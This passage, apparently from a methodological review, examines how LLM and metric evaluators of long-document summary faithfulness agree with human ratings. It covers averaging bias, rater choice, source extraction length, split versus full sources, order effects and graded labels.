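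A metric's overall correlation therefore depends on which errors the rated summaries contain. Newer summarisers make fewer errors and probably a different mix, so the 2022 ranking of metrics is mainly of historical interest. The sentence-level ratings are still useful because anyone can run a new evaluator on the same summaries.

### Whether raters overlook single errors

Both sets of ratings score faithfulness as a percentage, so a 40-sentence summary with two false statements gets 95%. Many other collections give each summary one yes-or-no label, which is supposed to follow the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues asked whether human labels follow it. They suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias.

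The researchers had their five LLM judges label every sentence in four collections, then compared the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels with the human label. The table shows for how many judges the mean correlated better with the human label than the minimum did. It also shows the share of human-approved summaries in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence, and how many of those sentences were found unfaithful on manual review.

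| Collection | Sentences per summary | Mean fits better | Approved but flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 judges | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The manual reviews are the most direct evidence, and they show that some approved texts almost certainly contain real errors. For example, one approved news summary says Barcelona are six points clear, but the source says the manager is six games from the title.

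The correlations are harder to interpret. The mean is clearly better than the minimum, statistically, only on HaluEval, where the most accurate judge correlated 0.47 with the labels using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. HaluEval's creators assumed that existing news summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions, and nobody read and approved the summaries. The errors found in the existing summaries therefore don't show how raters combine sentences. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions rather than summaries, and in a manually checked sample, 54% of its sentences were fragments or too unclear to label.

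DiverSumm matters most for the question of length because it has the longest summaries, and the mean won there for only three of the five judges. Its labels are also poorly suited to the test. Of its 563 summaries, 293 come from arXiv and GovReport, and the labels for these are based on sentence-by-sentence ratings by Koh and colleagues. DiverSumm's creators counted a summary as faithful if most raters had found every sentence consistent. This builds the strict rule into the labels, and no rater gave an overall verdict, where they could have missed an error. Some of the confirmed errors are also trivial, such as the stock sentence "This report will be updated as events warrant" in a GovReport summary.

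A near-tie between the minimum and the mean doesn't rule out averaging by raters either. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the two correlated equally well with the labels when 40% of the labels came from averaging. People may also forgive more errors as summaries get longer, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary length, so this is untested.

Rating smaller units may not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two collections in which people had rated single sentences, and split each sentence into about five claims. The mean fitted better in all ten comparisons. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that raters had approved in the first collection and 9.8% in the second. A manual review of ten such sentences from each collection confirmed four and five errors, respectively. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 where the source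 had 21-0386. Such a slip is easy to miss in an otherwise correct sentence, which is an argument for the clause-sized units of Krishna and colleagues.

### Who the raters are and what they find hard

The choice of raters can matter more than averaging bias. The LLM judge that Narayanan tested agreed with SummEval's experts but hardly at all with its crowdworkers. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of their variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

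The crowd's ratings could therefore hardly distinguish one summariser from another. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd's ratings stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for rater noise with the attenuation formula does not reveal the problem. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. The correction would raise the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leave its correlation with the crowd at 0.03.

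Reliability can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In SummEval, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in the second round, after the experts had seen one another's scores. The second-round ratings may well be better, but they are no longer independent, and the usual reliability formulas assume that they are.

There is firmer evidence that the choice of raters affects accuracy when they check facts in long texts. When Krishna and colleagues planted errors in SQuALITY summaries, crowdworkers classified 62% of clauses correctly and freelancers with professional writing experience about 90%. Unlike in SummEval, each item had a known right answer. Of 13 collections that Narayanan checked, only SummEval allows a comparison of two groups' ratings of individual texts, and its articles are short. Making that comparison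 for long summaries would require new ratings.

A language model judge that agrees reasonably well with human raters overall may still find different cases hard to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared SummEval's raters with 17 language models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated, and measured how far the actual ratings fell from the predictions. Large gaps for a summary mean that the group rating it finds it hard to rate consistently.

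Between the experts and the seven largest judges, Spearman's correlation was 0.69 for the estimated quality of summaries but only 0.09 for how hard they were to rate. Noise explains some of the difference, since a gap averaged over three experts is a rough measure of difficulty and would correlate weakly with anything. Comparing consistency with coherence is more informative. Across all raters and judges, consistency ratings counted as hard more often for the models (75%) than for people (51%), while coherence ratings counted as hard more often for people (57%) than for the models (35%).

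Source length was one of the features associated with cases that were easy for people and hard for models. Others included the number of digits for consistency and the degree of compression for coherence. The associations were weak, and no source exceeded 540 words, so they are a reason to check for the same pattern in long documents but do not show how large the effect would be there.

### What a high correlation certifies

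A high correlation with human ratings shows that an evaluator ranks a particular set of summaries much as a particular group of people did when they followed a particular rating procedure. A developer therefore has good reason to trust the evaluator to rank summarisers similar to the ones that produced those summaries, for readers similar to the raters.

When human raters tolerate isolated errors, an evaluator that misses those errors can agree with the ratings better than one that catches every error. Zhang and colleagues make this point about rankings of faithfulness metrics. High agreement therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is strict. For a medical summary, where one wrong dose matters more than forty correct sentences, the evaluator with the lower correlation might be the better choice. A test with known errors can show how strict an evaluator is, because the right answer doesn't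 depend on what raters noticed.

The correlation also doesn't show how the evaluator will perform on longer texts. The LongEval summaries average little more than 200 words, and the longest summaries rated by Koh and colleagues come from models limited to 512 tokens of output. The candidates in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are about 18 times as long as that limit. None of these studies had the same people rate comparable texts at several lengths, so a drop in agreement on longer texts could come from the evaluator, the raters or both.

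## Experiments that vary how much of the source the evaluator reads

If the summaries and their human ratings stay the same and only what the evaluator reads changes, any change in agreement must come from the evaluator. Wu et al. ran this experiment with GPT-4 as the evaluator, using human ratings collected by Koh et al. and Krishna et al. In their method, Extract-then-Evaluate, a program picks sentences from the source until they reach a set number of tokens, then puts them back in their original order. GPT-4 scores the summary against this extract as if it were the whole source.

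They tried six ways of picking the sentences:

- LEAD takes the opening of the source, whatever the summary contains.
- ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-1+2 pick the sentences that cover as many as possible of the summary's single words, its word pairs, or both.
- BERTScore does the same by matching embeddings.
- NLI uses an entailment model to find source sentences that a summary sentence entails or contradicts.

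Each ran with limits of 128, 256, 512, 768, 1,024, 1,536, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, for a total of 48 settings. The table compares GPT-4's Pearson correlation with human ratings when GPT-4 read the full source and when it read the extract Wu and colleagues report as best.

| Quality | Collection | Summaries | Full source | Best extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | arXiv | 204 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
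| Consistency | GovReport | 204 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness | PubMed | 40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness | SQuALITY | 40 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Relevance | arXiv | 204 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Relevance | GovReport | 204 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Extraction did better in every row, and on SQuALITY it cut the reported cost per summary from $0.14 to $0.04. The weakest result is for relevance on GovReport, where plain ROUGE-1 reached 0.53. ROUGE-1 was helped there by a reference that the raters had also used but GPT-4 never saw.

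### A curve that rises and then falls

The correlation usually depended on the length of the extract. These are the results for consistency on GovReport when ROUGE-1 picked the sentences:

| Token limit | Average extract, tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 65 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 226 | 0.29 |
| 512 | 478 | 0.47 |
| 768 | 740 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 1,536 | 1,511 | 0.62 |
| 2,048 | 2,021 | 0.55 |
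| 4,096 | 3,822 | 0.51 |
| Full source | – | 0.33 |

The rise occurs because the summaries average 500 tokens, and an extract shorter than that can't contain the evidence for all of their claims. At the lowest limit, at least a quarter of the extracts were empty, apparently because the best-matching sentence was too long to fit.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the "lost in the middle" problem, the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. This is plausible, but they did not vary the position of the evidence within a prompt of fixed length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from other effects of length. Irrelevant sentences might also make unsupported claims appear supported, as in the calculation for the maximum over chunks.

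Other curves have different shapes. For relevance on arXiv, all three ROUGE variants did best at 4,096 tokens, the longest length tested. On PubMed, most ROUGE results from 512 tokens upwards are between 0.64 and 0.72, with no clear peak.

The choice of sentences given to GPT-4 often affected its agreement with human ratings more than the number of sentences did. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on GovReport, the correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.29 with LEAD and between 0.59 and 0.61 with the ROUGE variants. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the method of selecting sentences differed. LEAD did much better on arXiv, where its correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the ROUGE variants, which also took most of their sentences from the start of the paper. A paper's introduction tends to state its main claims, but the opening of a government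 report or a short story leaves out much of what a summary will mention.

### Problems with the full-source baseline

The size of the gain depends on the full-source condition, which may be unreliable. Many of the "full" GovReport sources were truncated to fit GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens.

The reported costs suggest a larger problem. The paper gives $0.10 as the cost of a full-source judgment on GovReport, which covers about 3,300 tokens at the stated price of $0.03 per 1,000. But its length table lists an average of 3,822 tokens for the 4,096-token extracts, and a full report can't be shorter than an extract from it. With the summary added, a full-source judgment should have cost at least $0.13, and up to $0.24 if the prompt filled the context window.

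This could be an accounting error, or GPT-4 may have read much less of each report than the paper describes. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, although the full-source correlations on GovReport (0.33 for consistency and 0.12 for relevance) are close to the LEAD results at 1,536 tokens (0.32 and 0.07) and well below those at 4,096 (0.44 and 0.27).

SQuALITY's stories average 4,331 tokens, so extracts of up to 4,096 tokens contain nearly the whole text. Yet the evaluator's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.62 to 0.73 across the six extraction methods, compared with 0.51 when it reads the full source. Removing about a twentieth of a story should not improve the correlation that much. GPT-4's randomness is an unlikely explanation, because when Wu and colleagues scored ten texts ten times each, only one text's score ever changed. More likely, small changes to the prompt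 shift a few scores, which is enough to move the correlation by 0.1 or more when there are only 40 summaries.

The first 4,096 tokens of the source are therefore a useful second baseline. The next table also gives the average over the nine settings that Wu and colleagues recommend (the three ROUGE variants, each at 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 tokens). This average is less favorable than the best result from the 48 settings, but Wu and colleagues based their recommendation on the same data.

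| Quality and collection | Full source | First 4,096 tokens | Average of nine ROUGE settings | Settings above full source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, arXiv | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 23 of 48 |
| Consistency, GovReport | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 31 of 48 |
| Faithfulness, PubMed | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 29 of 48 |
| Faithfulness, SQuALITY | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 34 of 48 |
| Relevance, arXiv | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 3 of 48 |
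| Relevance, GovReport | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 40 of 48 |

Against the second baseline, the gain for consistency remains on GovReport, disappears on PubMed, and shrinks from 0.34 to 0.05 on SQuALITY. For relevance on arXiv, the recommended settings do worse than either baseline.

### Small samples and the best of 48

Wu and colleagues chose the best setting for each row using the same ratings they used to report its correlation. The chosen settings vary considerably: ROUGE-2 at 512 tokens on SQuALITY, NLI at 2,048 on PubMed, and ROUGE-1 at 1,024 for consistency on arXiv. Sometimes a setting they didn't choose had a higher Pearson correlation, as with ROUGE-2 at 768 tokens on SQuALITY (0.87) and ROUGE-1 at 2,048 for relevance on GovReport (0.38).

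Choosing the best setting this way inflates its measured correlation. If ten settings all had a true correlation of 0.7 and independent sampling errors, the best of them would show a correlation of about 0.8 on average when tested on 40 summaries. The real settings shared the same summaries, so their errors were related, which probably reduced the inflation. But there were 48 settings, and comparing more settings increases it. Choosing the setting on half of the sources and testing it on the other half would have removed the problem.

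On SQuALITY, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.24 to 0.71 for the full source and 0.73 to 0.92 for the best extract. On PubMed they overlap heavily, at 0.41 to 0.79 and 0.59 to 0.87. For consistency on GovReport they are 0.20 to 0.45 and 0.53 to 0.70, but that calculation treats 204 summaries of only 17 reports as independent, so the true intervals are wider. None of these intervals corrects for choosing the best extract after seeing the results. A proper test would also compare the two conditions summary by summary, since both used the same texts.

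Including or excluding a few texts can reverse the sign of a correlation on SQuALITY. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings, but they had included the human-written reference summaries. These raised the correlation because raters mostly considered them faithful and each one matches itself, which gives it a high ROUGE-1 score. When Wu and colleagues left the references out, the correlation was −0.33.

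The results also depend on the judge. With GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, the 48 correlations for consistency on GovReport ranged from −0.16 to 0.17, so no choice of extract made it a usable judge. It did better on PubMed, where the highest correlation was 0.61. Wu and colleagues saw similar trends with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and concluded that the method needs a model of GPT-4's scale.

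### What a similarity search leaves out

Five of the six extraction methods use the summary to search the source, which is often sensible for checking faithfulness. If a summary states that a programme cost $40 million, the source sentence with the programme's name and that figure is probably the evidence, and the judge no longer has to find it among thousands of tokens.

The same search can miss a contradiction. Suppose a summary states that an agency met its March deadline. An early page of the report quotes officials who expect to meet the deadline, but a later page records that delivery slipped to November. ROUGE will score the first passage higher because it shares more words with the summary, and the search may leave out the second. The judge then sees apparent support for a false claim, and nothing in the prompt indicates that a passage is missing.

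The NLI method's best correlation for consistency on GovReport was 0.38, far below ROUGE's 0.62, even though the method looks for contradictions as well as support, which should help here. This may be because the method treats the summary sentence as the premise and the source sentence as the hypothesis, the reverse of the usual direction in faithfulness checking. A short summary sentence seldom has enough information to show whether a more detailed source sentence is true.

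Omissions are even harder to judge from retrieved passages. If a report makes five recommendations and the summary mentions two, a similarity search will tend to return the passages about those two. GPT-4 must then decide whether the summary "captures all the main ideas" using only passages chosen for their similarity to the summary. Two summaries of the same report also get different passages, so GPT-4 has no common standard for comparing them.

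A generous limit reduces the bias from searching the source with the summary, since a 1,536-token extract for a 500-token summary has room for sentences that match only loosely. The relevance results fit the argument on arXiv, where 45 of the 48 settings did worse than the full source. On GovReport, most settings did better than the full source, but the full-source figure there is the most doubtful in the study. LEAD avoids this bias because it doesn't search with the summary, but it misses whatever comes later in the source.

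### Evaluators that read a few sentences per claim

Some evaluators build a separate extract for every sentence of the summary. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) describes one that finds the K source sentences most similar to a summary sentence and adds their neighbours to form snippets. The evaluator scores the summary sentence against each snippet with BARTScore and keeps the highest score. The summary's score is the mean over its sentences. On 90 summaries of scientific and biomedical papers, Kendall's τ with human ratings was 0.605 for K = 1, 0.610 for K = 3, 0.590 for K = 11 and 0.575 when the evaluator compared each summary sentence with every source sentence. BARTScore on the truncated source reached 0.440.

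The slow decline after K = 3 is expected under the maximum rule, since each extra snippet is another chance of false support, but it is also small enough to be noise. The practical gain was speed, as 15 summaries took 8 seconds with K = 3 and 134 seconds with every source sentence.

However, the human ratings in that test are biased towards extraction. To save effort, the raters judged three sentences per summary and saw only the two source snippets most similar to each, again according to sentence embeddings. If the search missed a contradiction, the raters probably missed it too. On 40 PubMed summaries from Krishna and colleagues, whose raters had the whole article, the same evaluator's τ was 0.29, compared with 0.22 for BARTScore on the truncated source. The summarisers and raters also differed, so the drop from about 0.6 can't all be due to what the raters read. Still, evaluators that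 read snippets should be tested against ratings from people who had the whole source.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) gave six faithfulness evaluators each retrieved sentence alone, then with one neighbouring sentence on either side, then with two. Most scores rose as context was added, but those from the two SummaC variants barely changed. On summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, the average score from AlignScore, an evaluator trained to measure how well one text supports another, rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64.

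The rise in the average score doesn't show better agreement with human ratings. Mujahid and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries, and more source text makes support easier to find for true and false claims alike. They interpret the rise as an improvement, and it may be one, since a legal argument often runs over several sentences. Testing this would require scoring unfaithful summaries too, to see whether the gap between their scores and those of faithful summaries widens.

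In the same study, claims that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower than specific ones on the legal and fiction collections. A sentence such as "the court found repeated failures in the investigation" may need evidence from several pages, which a single short extract can't supply. On answers drawn from several scientific papers, the trend was often the opposite, perhaps because different papers repeat the same point and any one of them is enough to support it.

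### Summaries in place of documents in search evaluation

Another way to save tokens is to give the evaluator a model-written summary of the source instead of sentences extracted from it. Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, where the evaluator judges how relevant a document is to a search query. GPT-4o summarised each document in about 80 or 120 tokens without seeing the query. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then graded the relevance of either the summary or the full document from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with those of professional assessors who had seen the full documents.

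The table gives a weighted Cohen's κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DL-19, DL-20 and RAG-24 are public test collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations.

| Judge | Collection | 80-token summary | 120-token summary | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DL-19 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | DL-20 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4o | RAG-24 | 0.493 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
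| Llama-3.1-8B | DL-19 | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DL-20 | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RAG-24 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.198 |

The summaries made almost no difference for GPT-4o. This is unsurprising on DL-19 and DL-20, where the documents were already short and the summaries reduced total input only from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens and from 4.1 to 3.8 million, respectively. Only RAG-24 is a real test, because its documents average about 363 tokens and the shorter summaries reduced total input from 13.3 to 7.7 million tokens. Its documents are still much shorter than a government report.

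Agreement with the human ranking of search systems also changed little. On DL-19, the ranking from GPT-4o's grades had a τ of 0.92 with the human ranking when it read 80-token summaries and 0.89 when it read full documents. On DL-20, τ was 0.94 in both cases. Mohtadi and colleagues had no system results for RAG-24, so they could not check the rankings on the only collection where the input became much shorter.

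Llama's results were less stable, and on RAG-24 they depended on the measure of agreement. With grades reduced to relevant or not relevant, Cohen's κ was higher for full documents (0.38) than for 120-token summaries (0.18), but Krippendorff's α was lower for full documents (0.12) than for the summaries (0.18).

Where agreement did improve, the reason may be that shorter texts made the judges stricter. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small open models graded between 45% and 67% of passages in DL-19 and DL-20 higher than the human assessors had. When another model shortened the passages and checked that their meaning was unchanged, the grades fell. Stricter grading brings an overly generous judge closer to human grades even if it understands the texts no better. The summary experiment fits this explanation. Llama rated 46.5% of the DL-19 documents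 irrelevant when it read them in full and 55.4% when it read 80-token summaries, compared with 55.0% for the human assessors.

The result may not apply to judgements of faithfulness. A document's gist is often enough to tell whether it answers a query, but checking a summary's claim can depend on a date or a qualification that an 80-token version drops. On RAG-24, the cost of judging fell from $35.10 to $22.50, but a model first has to read every document in full to summarise it, so the method saves money overall only if several judges or many queries reuse the same summaries.

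### The advice to use 1,000 to 2,000 tokens

Wu and colleagues recommend giving the judge 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of source, selected with ROUGE, and making sure that the extract is longer than the summary. This was reasonable advice for checking faithfulness with the GPT-4 of 2023, but it came from summaries that averaged 178 to 500 tokens. Keeping the extract longer than the text being judged matters more as that text grows, because a 2,000-token extract can't hold the evidence for a 9,000-token report. Scaling the extract with the text, or building one for each claim, would be closer to the reasoning behind the advice, but they tested neither with GPT-4.

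The advice also rests on results from a judge that is now more than three years old. No repeat of the length sweep with a model from 2025 or 2026 appears to be on arXiv, so it seems nobody has shown where the peak lies for current models, or whether there still is one. Later comparisons on human-rated summaries favour giving the evaluator the full context.

The closest recent study of the same summaries, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did not vary the length of the source. It used three small open models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, to score the arXiv and GovReport summaries rated by Koh and colleagues. For coverage on GovReport, Kendall's τ with human ratings was −0.06, −0.14 and −0.31 for the three models, and 0.58 for one version of SummaC. Two of the three models did far better on accuracy, at 0.52 and 0.66.

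Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the length of the reports, which they give as about 27,000 words. That figure is almost certainly a character count, because Wu and colleagues count an average of 8,553 tokens in the same reports. The correlations also appear to compare average scores for only 12 summarisers, and with so few, τ must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero. The models never judged the same summaries against a shorter source, so the low correlations could be due to weak judges, or to ratings based on a reference the models did not see, as easily as to the length of the reports.

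## Whole source against split or retrieved source on human-rated summaries

GPT-4o agreed with human labels about equally well whether it read the source whole or in separate parts. Wan and colleagues tested this on LongFormFact, a benchmark of 1,020 human-annotated summaries that they assembled from eight collections. Sources average 767 words in MultiNews, where each source is a small set of news articles, and 7,644 in DiverseSumm, where each source is ten articles about one event. The researchers converted all the annotations to either faithful or unfaithful. Where raters had used a scale, only the top score counted as faithful.

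For a split source, the evaluator gives a verdict M(dᵢ, sⱼ) on every pairing of a source part dᵢ with a summary sentence sⱼ. The verdict is 1 if the part supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The summary's score is

AGG over sentences j [ AGG over parts i M(dᵢ, sⱼ) ],

where each AGG is the minimum, mean or maximum. Suppose one of three source parts supports a summary's first sentence and none supports its second. The maximum over parts gives the sentences 1 and 0, and the mean over sentences then gives the summary 0.5. The minimum over parts gives both sentences 0, because it requires every part to support the sentence.

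The parts are the articles in a news collection or the sections of a scientific paper. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50, with the mean taken over summary sentences. MiniCheck is the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Collection | Summaries | Source, words | Parts | GPT-4o, full source | GPT-4o, maximum over parts | MiniCheck, maximum over parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
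| MultiNews | 90 | 767 | 3.4 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| QMSum | 90 | 1,253 | – | 64.3 | 60.7 | 55.7 |
| GovReport | 147 | 2,353 | – | 61.6 | 60.0 | 55.1 |
| PubMed | 40 | 3,299 | 6.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| arXiv | 146 | 4,806 | 5.6 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| SQuALITY | 40 | 5,946 | – | 76.7 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| ChemSumm | 90 | 5,975 | 15.4 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 377 | 7,644 | 10.0 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
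| Average | | | | 64.1 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The gap of 0.8 points between the two GPT-4o averages is too small to matter. Three collections have no natural parts, so GPT-4o should have received the same text in both conditions, yet its scores there differ by 1.6 to 3.9 points. On the five collections that do have parts, GPT-4o averages 62.1 with the full source and 61.0 with the maximum over parts. Weighting every summary equally, instead of every collection, widens the overall gap to about 2 points, mostly because of DiverseSumm.

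Splitting also cost more than twice as much, at $79.90 compared with $37.10 for the full source.

### Which rule to use for parts and sentences

The rule applied across source parts matters much more than whether the source is full or split. These are averages for the five collections with natural parts, again taking the mean over sentences. MiniCheck has no full-source result because it always divides long inputs into fixed-size chunks, so its first figure is for those chunks.

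| Evaluator | Full source | Minimum over parts | Mean over parts | Maximum over parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck | 61.0 (fixed chunks) | 51.7 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 51.2 |

The minimum does badly with the two stronger evaluators because a true sentence rarely has support in every part of the source. Llama, a small open model, shows the opposite pattern. With the maximum, it scored exactly 50 on arXiv and ChemSumm, which is the score an evaluator gets when it gives every summary the same verdict. This would happen if Llama approved too easily and, with many parts to check, found false support for every summary, but the paper doesn't report how many summaries it approved.

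Wan and colleagues also conclude that natural parts work better than fixed chunks, because MiniCheck averaged 63.3 with natural parts and 59.6 with its own fixed chunks. But the 59.6 was calculated using the maximum score over summary sentences, so one supported sentence is enough for a summary to pass, while the 63.3 was calculated using the mean. Natural parts lead by 63.3 to 62.3 when both use the mean, but fixed chunks lead by 63.5 to 62.3 when both use the minimum.

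Their test of chunk sizes can't show which size is best, because something other than chunk size must have changed between settings. GPT-4o averaged 59.6 on six collections with chunks of 1,024 tokens, 59.4 with the full source, and between 49.6 and 53.7 with chunks of 2,048 tokens or more. An average source from MultiNews, QMSum or GovReport fits into a single chunk of 8,192 tokens, so that setting should give almost the same results as the full source. However, GPT-4o scored 50.0 on all three with 8,192-token chunks, compared with 52.2, 64.3 and 61.6 with the full source.

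The better rule for summary sentences depends on how people made the labels. With the full source, GPT-4o did better with the minimum on arXiv (73.1, against 57.6 for the mean), GovReport (64.7 and 61.6) and DiverseSumm (60.6 and 57.4), where raters judged single sentences. It did better with the mean on MultiNews (52.2, against 38.1 for the minimum), QMSum (64.3 and 60.5) and ChemSumm (63.4 and 51.4), where raters judged the whole summary. Raters who give one overall verdict may well forgive an isolated error, though false alarms by GPT-4o would also favour the mean. All three rules give identical scores on the other two collections, probably because the comparison used labels for single sentences, so those collections can't show which rule is better.

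### Changing the order of the source

An evaluator's verdict shouldn't depend on the order of ten independent news articles. To test this, Wan and colleagues measured how similar each source document was to the summary, then placed the most similar ones at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. GPT-4o read the full source each time, with these balanced accuracies:

| Collection | Original order | Most similar at top | In the middle | At the bottom |
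|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The largest shift was a 7.8-point improvement on MultiNews, a net change of seven verdicts if half of the 90 labels there are faithful. All three new orders raised accuracy on PubMed and MultiNews and lowered it on the other collections. Averaged over collections, accuracy was 63.3 with the best evidence at the top, 61.7 in the middle and 63.1 at the bottom. The researchers interpret this as the "lost in the middle" effect, but the middle position was clearly the worst on only arXiv and ChemSumm. They also don't report repeated runs with the same order, which would show how much of the variation in accuracy is random.

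They still recommend judging each part separately and taking the maximum, although the full source scored slightly higher. An evaluator that sees one part at a time can't be affected by the order of the parts, and it loses little accuracy. This makes sense when the order is arbitrary and a sentence usually draws on one part. It is less suitable for DiverseSumm, whose summaries are meant to combine several articles. There, GPT-4o dropped from 57.4 to 53.0 with the maximum, and MiniCheck's 49.3 is no better than guessing.

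Judges that compare two summaries are also sensitive to their order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four LLM judges pairs of summaries of 200 science news articles, presenting each pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

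Most judges favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. Allowing ties and asking the judge to assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Their articles were also much shorter than a government report.

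### Retrieving a few passages for each sentence

The evaluator in *LongDocFACTScore* uses BARTScore to compare each summary sentence with only three snippets retrieved from the source, rather than with every part of it. BARTScore uses log probabilities, so its scores are negative. The evaluator keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these across the summary. For example, if the snippets score −2.1, −3.4 and −3.9 for the first sentence of a two-sentence summary and −4.0, −4.6 and −5.2 for the second, the summary's score is the mean of −2.1 and −4.0, or −3.05.

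The advantage over BARTScore on the truncated source was larger for PubMed papers (Kendall's τ of 0.61, compared with 0.39) than for arXiv papers (0.61, compared with 0.49). Adding neighbouring sentences to each snippet raised τ for the two sets combined only from 0.605 to 0.610.

The smaller advantage on the 40 PubMed summaries from LongEval (0.29 and 0.22) could be due to chance. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give a standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation r measured on n items. The 95% interval is

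tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × c/√(n − b)),

where b is 4 and c is √0.437 for Kendall's τ. The intervals for LongEval are roughly 0.08 to 0.47 and 0.01 to 0.41, so those ratings can't show that retrieval helped. Plain ROUGE-2 between summary and source reached 0.26 on the same texts.

On short news articles, which BARTScore doesn't need to truncate, adding retrieval changed its correlations with human ratings by at most 0.05. The larger gains on long papers therefore probably come from retrieving passages that truncation removes, and to a lesser extent from raters having seen only retrieved snippets.

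### Graded labels and newer summarisers

Balanced accuracies near 60 make these evaluators look worse than they are. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) tested eleven evaluators on summaries from four collections, using both binary labels and the percentage of sentences or clauses that raters found consistent. On the 293 arXiv and GovReport summaries that are also in LongFormFact, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was only 53.2, but its AUC was 82.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing would give 50. GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the raters' percentages.

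The evaluator ranked the summaries reasonably well, but its cut-off was too low. Zhong and Litman counted a summary as faithful if its average sentence score was at least 0.5, while the human label required every sentence to be consistent. A 15-sentence summary with two errors is unfaithful by the human label but easily passes the cut-off.

The choice of measure can also change which evaluator looks best. On LongEval, the rankings of the eleven evaluators by AUC and by Pearson's correlation were almost unrelated (Spearman's ρ of −0.09). The printed AUC values are consistent with only five of the 80 summaries being fully faithful, so the binary comparison depends on those five. Zhong and Litman recommend graded labels for long summaries unless most sentences are inconsistent.

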